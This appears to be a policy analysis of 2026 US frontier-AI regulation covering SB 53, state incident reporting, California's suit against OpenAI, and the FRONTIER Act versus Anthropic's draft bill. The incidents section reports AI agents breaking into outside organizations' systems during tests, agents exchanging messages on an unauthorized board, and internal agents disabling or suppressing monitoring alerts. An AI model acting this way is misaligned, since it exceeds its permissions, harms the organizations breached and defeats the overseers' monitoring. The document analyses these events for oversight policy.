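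The argument about competition is reasonable, and Anthropic had made much the same one in support of SB 53. But competition is also a serious problem for a law that enforces only what companies choose to promise. Anthropic, which had probably the best-known safety pledge in the industry, gave up the most demanding part as competition intensified, so a less committed company would presumably give up more.

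SB 53 could not have stopped Anthropic from dropping the pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic keeps that voluntary policy separate from its legal compliance framework, so changing the policy does not in itself break the law. Even if the pledge had been in the compliance framework, the company could have removed it by publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days, and no official could have rejected the justification.

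Two months before the change, Anthropic had written that the law would keep companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly" as models improved or competition grew. That claim was about transparency practices, which Anthropic kept and in some ways expanded, so the change did not contradict it. Anthropic also announced the retreat openly, and journalists reported it, but the publicity did not lead the company to restore the pledge. Disclosure can hold developers to high standards only if customers, employees or investors punish a company that lowers them, and there is little sign that they punished Anthropic.

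### The incidents of 2026

In the summer and fall, AI companies revealed that their models had repeatedly entered other organizations' computers during tests. The table gives the dates that are public. "By" marks the latest possible date where the exact one is unclear.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public learned | Reportable under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
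| Claude models enter three organizations' systems | From April | By July 30 | July 30 | Probably not |
| OpenAI models reach non-public data on Australian government websites | June | By November 16 | By November 16 | Probably not |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI | Unclear |
| OpenAI agents interact unexpectedly with US government websites | By late September | By late September | Late September | Probably not |
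| OpenAI's internal agents prove able to disable monitoring | By early October | By early October | Early October | Perhaps |

Hugging Face was the first to tell the public that it had been attacked. KQED reported that the company detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company did not know which model had powered the attacking agents. OpenAI's later technical report dated the attack to July 11–13. OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible and said so publicly the next day.

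Anthropic took longer than OpenAI to disclose its breaches. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the breaches dated back to April and that the tests had been misconfigured. Anthropic disclosed them on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement and at least three months after the earliest breach.

SB 53 covers such events only if they count as critical safety incidents. None is known to have come close to the law's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a fall in a victim's share price would not count toward the $1 billion. The law's loss-of-control category requires an injury, and none of these events is known to have caused one.

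The remaining category, the only one that does not require an injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The law's exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably does not apply, because the test that led to the Hugging Face attack measured hacking ability. But breaking out of a sandbox, an isolated test environment, is not obviously the same as deceiving the developer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in August that the supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorized message board, which looks more like concealment.

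Even the basic description of the attack is disputed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, called it a reason to take loss of control seriously and told Fortune (2026) that there was "no human in the loop". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to the phrase "loss of human control". She argued that people were confusing autonomy with a faulty reward function in a system doing its assigned task, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. On her reading, OpenAI had built a bad test, and a court might find no deception.

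LawAI, a legal research group, examined the reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois and concluded that whether they covered the attack "seems far from clear". Mowshowitz was more definite and wrote that the attack would not trigger any reporting requirement without 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That goes too far, since the rules on deception require neither. But his practical complaint is right. OpenAI itself called the attack unprecedented, and a company should not need a legal opinion to know whether it has to report something like that. Wiener seems to agree, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that he considered the gap a mistake.

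The monitoring discovery fits the definition better. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If an agent did this during ordinary work, it was subverting OpenAI's controls outside any test. The state would still have to show that the agent used deception and that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

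If the Hugging Face attack was reportable, OpenAI had 15 days from its discovery on July 20, or until August 4, to report it. OpenAI announced it publicly two weeks before that deadline. The deadline would not have forced Anthropic to act sooner either, because a company that discovers an April breach in late July has until August to report it.

Counting the deadline from discovery is fair to a company that looks for problems, but it lets a company that monitors its models badly avoid the deadline by not noticing them. After the attack, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). SB 53 requires developers to disclose how they manage the risks of internal use, but it doesn't specify how closely they must monitor their models.

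Incidents reported to the state also may not become public. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, as are the summaries of internal risks that developers send to the Office of Emergency Services. The office must publish an annual report on the incidents, but it anonymizes and combines them. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first annual report as due on January 1, 2027. Developers may therefore have filed reports in 2026 that the public doesn't know about. If OpenAI had done only what SB 53 required, the public might still not know whose agents attacked Hugging Face.

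### What California learned by asking

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation after the attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. He sued in November, and the complaint said OpenAI had told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reported that this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* pointed out that these were OpenAI's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

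The number is probably the best evidence so far against relying on publication alone. A government lawyer got a fuller count by asking questions than the public had got from months of voluntary reports. Bonta's office still said that OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions" and that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg", according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that it had engaged constructively with his office and would continue to. No court has ruled on these claims.

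A breach of SB 53 might matter to the lawsuit because California's unfair competition law covers any unlawful business practice. California asked for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total. A court might instead count every person OpenAI misled, and the sum could be far larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

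### Measuring transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100, with one point for each listed kind of information they disclose. The topics include training data, computing power, risks and how people use the models. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 41 points, compared with 58 in 2024.

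| Company | Score out of 100, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| Meta | 31 |
| xAI | 14 |

The researchers changed the questions and the list of companies between the two editions, which may explain part of the fall. Still, the scores fit Anthropic's argument that voluntary disclosure weakens under competition. They don't measure the effect of SB 53, because the law was not yet in force. Future scores may not measure it well either, because a developer could comply fully with the law and still lose points for keeping its training data secret. IBM's first place is another reason for caution, since the index rewards openness in general and IBM is not among the companies whose models most worry safety advocates.

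For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade companies on their safety practices, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. No company got better than a C+ in the December 2025 edition. According to KQED, the institute has since warned that many companies building frontier models are quietly walking back their safety commitments. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so one might discount its grades a little, but the warning is plausible given what happened to Anthropic's pledge.

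### Did disclosure lead to stronger rules?

Defenders of disclosure can reply that it was meant to be only part of the solution. Anthropic argued in 2025 that disclosure would help policymakers decide whether to regulate further, and in 2026 policymakers became much more willing to regulate.

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but in August, within weeks of the attack, it asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model getting past another organization's security and compromising its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protections against models that circumvent a developer's internal security.

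On September 4, Wiener and the lawmakers who wrote the New York and Illinois laws asked the leading companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with outside verification. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that they wrote that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, Newsom signed an executive order that sought to speed up oversight and called for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents. Anthropic's draft federal bill kept California's threshold for catastrophic risk but would require a developer to report a model that breaks containment and gets into outside systems.

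OpenAI's announcement probably contributed to all of this. Without it, Hugging Face would have known that AI agents had attacked it but perhaps not where they came from. Lawmakers might have blamed criminals and learned little from the attack about testing at leading companies. This is a good argument for disclosure but a much weaker one for SB 53, because it is unclear whether the law required OpenAI to tell even the state. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* noted that "OpenAI revealed the event itself".

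David Krueger, who runs the advocacy group Evitable, told Common Dreams, "Let's not celebrate them for telling us about it," and said he would celebrate when OpenAI stopped putting his life at risk. His criticism of OpenAI is fair, but giving companies less reason to be candid would be a mistake. California's lawsuit draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, which may make the next company that discovers such an attack less willing to report it. A broader legal duty to report would help, because the company could no longer avoid trouble by staying silent.

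It is also hard to separate the effect of disclosure from the effect of the attack. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and tighter controls on agents. Those changes came after its agents had already broken into another company. The indirect benefit of transparency depends partly on luck if it requires an incident that is alarming but not catastrophic.

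OpenAI's proposed amendment would require companies to monitor their models, which would make the law less dependent on what they happen to notice. A duty to monitor is a safety standard, so the amendment would go beyond disclosure, and officials would have to decide how much monitoring is enough.

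## Who may stop a dangerous model: Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act

Monitoring a model is of little use if nobody can act on the findings. No American statute clearly gives an official the power to stop a dangerous model, but two federal bills from 2026 would. The FRONTIER Act, now before the House, would let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to stop, while Anthropic's draft, the AEGIS Act, would require the Secretary to ask a federal judge to order it.

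Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They took it from a 269-page discussion draft they had released in June. Anthropic translated its own June framework into a draft bill, which it shared privately with a few congressional offices. *Politico* published Anthropic's draft on October 16.

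### One model under the two bills

Suppose a company has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Over the past three years, the company has earned $30 billion and spent $60 billion on AI. Its engineers already use the model, and it plans to release the model to customers on March 10. On March 1, an outside evaluator finishes a review and concludes that attackers could use the model to disable hospital computers across a region, which might kill hundreds of people.

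The table compares Anthropic's draft with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Both would allow a halt only for an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Private, with a license from Commerce | Private, registered with Commerce |
| Who hires the evaluator | The developer | The developer |
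| Evaluator's warning of an imminent catastrophe | To Commerce within 72 hours | To Commerce within 72 hours |
| Who orders a halt | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
| What Commerce must show | An imminent catastrophic risk | An imminent catastrophic risk that no alternative would prevent |
| What the court does | Reviews a final order after it takes effect | Decides every question itself before any halt |
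| What a halt can cover | Development, release and internal use | Development, release and internal use |

Under either bill, Commerce would hear from the evaluator by March 4.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could then issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without waiting for a technical assessment. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing that there was no time. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it.

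If the company received the order on March 5, it could request a hearing by March 15, and the Secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would expire by April 19. To keep the model off the market after that, the Secretary would need to issue a final order with a full written finding. The final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on fresh findings. The company could then go to the federal district court in Washington, where a judge could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could face up to 10 years in prison.

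Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would spend the days after March 4 writing a petition. Hashim, who analyzed the draft for Transformer, found that the department would have to make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings. The judge would decide everything "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. If the judge had not ruled by March 10, the company could release the model on schedule.

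The House sponsors also relied on the courts at first. A June opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, described a proposal that would let a state or federal attorney general ask a court to block a model that an evaluator found too dangerous. By July, the sponsors' bill gave the Secretary the power to block such a model.

### Choosing and paying the evaluator

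The evaluator matters under both bills because it may be the only outsider to have examined the model closely. Both bills would let the developer choose its evaluator. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Anthropic's draft would let the developer pay the evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

Under that condition, a company cannot pay more for a favorable report, but after an unfavorable one it can hire a different evaluator. Evaluators under Anthropic's draft would certify their own qualifications, and Commerce could not set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called licensing the bare minimum for an auditing system, because without it evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome reviews. He doubted that Anthropic would trust OpenAI to choose a good evaluator.

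The FRONTIER Act deals with this better. Before licensing an evaluator, Commerce would have to find that it was independent of the AI industry and that its methods were adequate. An evaluator that was too lenient would risk losing its whole business. Commerce would have to revoke the evaluator's license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had recommended a fix that the developer ignored.

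But the Act would also make licensed evaluators immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. An evaluator that carelessly approved a dangerous model might lose its license but would owe the victims nothing. Developers could still shop around among the licensed firms.

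Supporters of private evaluators argue that the government cannot just run the tests, because adequate tests do not exist yet. The Washington Examiner piece pointed out that the strongest independent work comes from a few small organizations, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. This is a good reason to let several organizations try different methods, but it does not justify letting each developer pick its own evaluator. Commerce could assign licensed evaluators at random, as Anthropic suggested in June for high-stakes cases.

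The FRONTIER Act has other weaknesses. Only a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed evaluator. A developer with $4 billion in revenue and $50 billion in AI spending would need only an annual audit of whether it had followed its own safety framework. Anthropic's June framework would require a developer of that size to have an independent evaluator. The Commerce Department could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds but not lower them, even though dangerous models will probably become cheaper to train.

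The Act would also start slowly. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Developers would then have up to a year to comply after Commerce licensed the first evaluator able to take on a client, so required evaluations might not begin until a year and a half after the law passed. The swarm of AI agents that Amodei warned about in September might exist by then.

Anthropic's draft gives evaluators better access to information. Bullock credited it for this and for keeping evaluators employed continuously, although he thought the access rules needed more work and might violate the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches.

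### Standards that Commerce could update

Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them at least once a year. A developer could then break the law by having a weak framework, which is impossible under SB 53. The evaluator would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Commerce could order an extra assessment at any time.

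Anthropic's draft gives the Commerce Department almost no power to write rules. Hashim thought this was indefensible for a company that expects AI to advance so quickly, because only Congress could strengthen the standards later. He is right, and the omission is hard to reconcile with the fact that Anthropic earlier wanted regulators to be able to update SB 53.

Bullock offered a partial defense, arguing that the powers to write rules and to shut models down are the ones a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse. Someone who distrusts the executive branch might therefore want to limit both, even while taking the risks seriously. This defense is stronger for shutdowns than for rules. An agency writes rules in public and they apply to every large developer, so they are a clumsy way to punish one company.

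### What would justify a halt

Much of the press criticism concerned the threshold for deaths. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the government could not block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to the FRONTIER Act, and both bills took their figures from California law. Anthony Cimino of Anthropic pointed to companies' liability for smaller harms and said it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds", but he did not propose a new one.

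The bills differ more in the kinds of harm they cover. The three in Anthropic's draft are biological weapons, cyberattacks and models evading their developer's control. The FRONTIER Act also covers models that help with chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, or that commit serious crimes such as murder or extortion without meaningful human oversight.

The requirement that a risk be imminent may matter more than the number of deaths. It works in the hospital example, where the model has a known ability and a release date, but it works poorly for loss of control, because nobody knows when a model might escape, and by the time an escape is clearly imminent it may be too late for an order. Neither bill specifies how likely the catastrophe must be. Neither bill's power to halt a model would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, since in early July, before the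 attack, an official would have struggled to convince anyone that the tests posed an imminent risk of 50 deaths.

Both bills would be better than California's law at getting such an attack reported. The FRONTIER Act treats any loss of control as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, and gives the developer 72 hours to report it. OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack by around July 23, three days after it linked the attack to its own agents. Anthropic's draft would require a report when a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems. However, Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, thought the draft's reporting deadlines were weaker than those in some state laws.

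Commerce would face a much harder task under Anthropic's draft. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode calling the burden of proof "absurdly high". The department would have to explain why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and the court would have to consider the costs of a halt but would not have to consider the costs of doing nothing.

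Leaving out an instruction to weigh the danger is perhaps less lopsided than it sounds. Commerce would have to prove an imminent catastrophe before the judge weighed anything, so the judge would already have the danger in mind. But the instruction to weigh harm to the developer still invites a judge to refuse to stop the model, and it is hard to see what harm could justify that once Commerce had proved that the model might soon kill more than 50 people and that nothing else would prevent it.

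Cimino said that Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they do for urgent workplace and chemical dangers, and that a power this large needed protection against abuse. He agreed that the bar for using the power could not be so high that nobody used it. Mowshowitz rejected the comparison because mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible. He added that the workplace safety law lets the government get a temporary court order without notifying the employer. Anthropic could answer some of the criticism by copying that provision.

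### Would the draft make a halt harder than it is now?

Calvin thought Anthropic's draft would protect the public less than existing law does, because the draft would stop states and their courts from suspending a model to prevent a catastrophe, while making the federal power very hard to use. Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, agreed that the draft would make it harder for a court to block a dangerous model.

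This is the most damaging criticism of the draft. Several of the states suing OpenAI have asked judges to halt its testing of advanced models, and if Calvin's reading is right, Anthropic's draft would rule out that remedy. The FRONTIER Act would probably still allow it, because states could enforce general laws that do not target AI developers. The suits may fail. A single federal procedure would have advantages over eight state ones, but only if someone could realistically use it.

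Cimino promised to revise the draft to make clear that states would keep an important role in areas such as standards for independent evaluators and a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. He did not say whether state courts could still order a halt.

### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic has good reason to fear an official who can stop its models at will. On June 12, 2026, it halted access to two of its most advanced models because of new federal export controls, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explained that the controls concerned foreign users, but Anthropic cut off all users rather than risk a violation. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

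Officials had flagged a technique involving the models as dangerous. Anthropic disputed this, noted that rival models could do the same thing, and complained that the government had shown it almost none of the evidence. No neutral body could settle the disagreement.

Anthropic also had reason to distrust the administration's motives. Earlier in 2026 it had made public a dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its technology. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then banned federal agencies from using Anthropic's products and declared the company a supply-chain risk. Judge Rita Lin blocked these measures in March, as FedScoop's *Record 'has gotten worse for the government' in Anthropic dispute, judge says* reported. She later ruled that the designation was retaliation for the company's public criticism and was not based on a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic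 Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. Her ruling does not show that the June export controls were also retaliation.

In some ways, the FRONTIER Act would have improved on what happened in June. The Secretary would have had to state the basis for a provisional order, send Congress a copy within three days, and let Anthropic see all the information behind the order if it asked for a hearing. But the order could have lasted 45 days, more than twice as long as the June suspension, before any court reviewed the evidence. If the Secretary had let the order expire, a court might never have reviewed it.

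Companies could still go to court to claim that the Act itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, was unconstitutional. But a company with Anthropic's complaint against the Pentagon, that an official had used a lawful power to punish it for speaking, might have to wait for a final order. This is a serious flaw in the FRONTIER Act, and its supporters should want to fix it before giving the power to an administration that a judge has already found to have retaliated against a developer.

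Anthropic's draft deals with the problem by making the government wait instead. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic worried more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. The journalist Kelsey Piper reached a similar view. Their inference is plausible, though the provisions would also protect a smaller company that had offended the president.

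Anthropic's draft might not prevent a repeat of the June restrictions. It would bar every federal agency except Commerce from suspending a model, and Commerce would need a judge's approval. But the June restrictions were export controls, and Cimino said the draft would not replace those or the government's other national security powers. The FRONTIER Act contains a similar bar, which explicitly names the president, but it applies only when officials act because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so an administration could avoid it by giving a different reason. On Cimino's account, Anthropic's draft would weaken the new safety power while leaving in place the power the government used against the company.

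As a compromise, the Secretary could issue an order that took effect at once and lapsed after a week unless a judge upheld it. In the hospital example, an order served on March 5 would expire on March 12, so a company that was right about its model would lose two days of sales. If the June restrictions had worked this way, the government would have had to show a judge its evidence within a week or let Anthropic resume business. Mowshowitz wanted a similar formal power to take a model down first, which the company could then quickly challenge in court. Anthropic had also offered lawmakers a temporary restriction of this kind in its June framework, but the draft bill it circulated requires a court order first.

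### Anthropic's reply and the state of the bills

The draft's critics approved of parts of it. Hashim thought its rules on company security, containment failures and automated AI research were better than the FRONTIER Act's. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with going further than other frontier developers. Mowshowitz condemned the draft before reading it in full, relying on other people's readings, but later called its coverage of internal use a big improvement. Calvin also found parts of it sensible.

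They all complained that a bill proposed in October should have been stronger than one written in July. The attack on Hugging Face had made stricter rules politically easier, and Bullock expected other lawmakers to introduce much more ambitious bills on embedded auditors within months. Cimino replied that the draft left out some things Anthropic would eventually like to see in law, partly because the company was still working out how to turn Amodei's ideas about pacing into legislation. Mowshowitz answered that when you circulate a bill, you are telling people what you want. A weak opening proposal from the company best known for warning about AI does give other developers an easy reason to resist anything tougher.

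Besides the changes on state powers, Cimino said Anthropic was considering stricter rules for reporting incidents and ways to stop developers from seeking out lenient evaluators. It planned to propose requirements for evaluators soon and to explore over the following months how the government could adjust the pace of frontier development across the industry. On the power to block models, he promised only to continue the discussion. On November 5, two days after the midterm elections, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals.

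In September, Semafor reported that a Senate bill by Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar was the only one with a real chance of passing before 2027. Cruz described it as addressing catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", which would leave out a model that escapes control on its own. In late October, Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report by Punchbowl, a news outlet covering Congress, that the senators had come close to proposing the bill but that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold. It is unclear what they disagreed about. Anthropic may have wanted a weaker power to block models, or a bill that covers more dangers, as its own draft does.

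Before the elections, Mowshowitz expected control of the House, and probably the Senate, to change. He opposed any deal in the lame-duck session, the weeks before the new Congress meets in January, because he thought safety advocates could get a better bill afterwards. Waiting is risky if the dangers are as close as Amodei believes. A new majority would also still need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses, and Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces".

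## State laws and federal preemption

The federal bills would also determine which state laws remain in force. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, can leave the public with less protection than if Congress had done nothing. From 2028, for example, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit. If Congress required developers only to publish their safety frameworks, and barred states from regulating those developers, Illinois could no longer require the audits. If Congress instead set minimum requirements that states could exceed, developers would have to obey both laws.

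### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI regulation. Congress offered no federal rules in exchange. An analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee's website argued that the ban would cover nearly everything a modern computer can do, and that a clause that appeared to preserve civil liability would not preserve any of it.

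Amodei opposed the ban in his *New York Times* essay that June. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states* quoted him calling the ban "far too blunt an instrument". He thought that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years and that the ban would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. According to CryptoSlate, he suggested that states adopt narrow disclosure rules that would apply only until Congress set a national standard.

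On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. By then, many others also opposed it, including some Republicans in Congress, so the vote is weak evidence of Anthropic's influence.

### The December 2025 executive order

Republicans in Congress tried again that autumn, through the annual defense bill. A draft executive order leaked in November described SB 53 as resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risk, according to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*.

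Trump signed an order on December 11 directing the attorney general to set up a team of lawyers solely to fight state AI regulation in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). States whose rules counted as "onerous" would lose access to some federal broadband money.

A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, as Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, pointed out at the time. The administration has to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute.

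A legal challenge can put pressure on a state to weaken its AI law. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged Colorado's 2024 law on AI and discrimination in court. Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that the Justice Department joined the case against the law, and that Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. The court blocked enforcement three days later. In May 2026 the governor signed a milder replacement, before any court had ruled on whether the original was lawful. A state with a frontier AI law might also choose to weaken it rather than spend years defending it.

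### The Great American AI Act

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a June 2026 discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, offered federal rules in exchange for preemption. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked in the Trump White House, had earlier proposed a simpler exchange in a model statute. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) combined transparency rules for frontier developers with a three-year "learning period" in which they would not face a patchwork of state rules.

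The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Large frontier developers would have to hire federally licensed auditors within a year and undergo an audit every six months. States would keep their general laws, common-law remedies and rules on what happens after a model's release.

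State attorneys general could request incident reports and could sue developers that broke the federal rules, for up to $1 million per violation per day. But if the federal attorney general later sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to stop while the federal one continued. An administration friendly to a company could therefore take over a state's lawsuit and settle it cheaply.

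The federal transparency and audit rules would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. This shared deadline would at least prevent Congress from letting the federal rules lapse while state laws remained preempted. But three years is a long time if AI advances as quickly as Amodei expects.

Lawyers disagreed about how many state laws the draft would displace. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) expected courts to find that it displaced more state laws, because its definition of development included deciding before release whether a model was safe enough.

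Bullock compared the draft with a federal law that stops states from regulating slaughterhouses. California had banned the sale of certain pork, and the Supreme Court struck down the ban because it worked as a command to slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, a state could not get around the draft by banning the sale of models that had not been safety-tested during development. Bullock thought the draft would also override a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps several states' child-safety rules for chatbots. Trahan's own office said the draft would override a California law on disclosing training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

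He called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good. His main worry was that it would block laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the risks might be clearer. The attack on Hugging Face, which became public the same month as his article, strengthens this argument, because states could use what they learned from the attack only if Congress left them free to legislate.

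The version that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, was narrower. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan announced that she would turn this clause into a floor, allowing state laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

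It could be difficult for anyone to decide which laws are more protective. For example, a state might require incident reports within 24 hours but only when someone was hurt, while federal law allows 72 hours but covers every loss of control. Neither law would be stricter overall. Congress could avoid the problem by letting companies comply with both.

### State laws after SB 53

Several states have gone beyond SB 53, and Anthropic has supported most of these efforts.

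| State measure | Main addition to SB 53 | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | 72-hour incident reports and an oversight office that can write some rules | Supported the signed law |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Endorsed it |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Standards for independent AI auditors | Unclear |
| Massachusetts proposal | Independent evaluations every four months | Supported it |

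Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. One of Anthropic's founders had criticized an earlier version of the act, but the company welcomed the final law while continuing to ask for a federal one. The act creates an office with rulemaking power inside New York's Department of Financial Services. That power could matter, because SB 53 gives no California agency a way to demand better safety frameworks. Bullock cites xAI, which he says complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare, general account of its safety practices. But he doubted that a financial regulator in New York could supervise California software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could.

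Illinois's SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few of these exist for frontier AI, and the law does not expressly authorize any agency to write them. The developer also pays the auditor, and Bullock thought that only the uncertain threat of a lawsuit would discourage companies from hiring a lenient auditor.

California's two laws, which Newsom signed in September 2026, might help with this. AB 1405 began as a plan for a state register of AI auditors, with a way to report misconduct. If California's standards for auditors become widely accepted, Illinois could end up relying on them.

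Under the original 2025 version of SB 813, private bodies would have certified AI models, and developers could have used the certificate as a defense in injury lawsuits. That would have conflicted with Anthropic's later view that complying with safety rules should not protect a company from liability. CBS News described the signed law as an auditing law, but it is unclear whether any of the original defense survived. If it did, an injured person in California could have a weaker claim against a certified developer than against an uncertified one.

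The Massachusetts proposal is the most demanding of the group. It would require outside evaluations more often than the twice-yearly audits in the Great American AI Act. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported in September that Anthropic and safety groups supported the proposal, while OpenAI and Google opposed it. Anthropic's support is good evidence that the company does not simply want the weakest rules it can get.

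### Anthropic's condition for preemption

In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic wrote that Congress should not override state law without a rigorous federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, the company wrote, Congress should displace state rules only on the specific subjects it regulates, such as testing for catastrophic risk or licensing evaluators, and courts should resolve any ambiguity in favor of the states.

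The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in the autumn would have overridden state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. These subjects are similar to those in the June framework. The draft would still have allowed state laws on whistleblowers and child protection.

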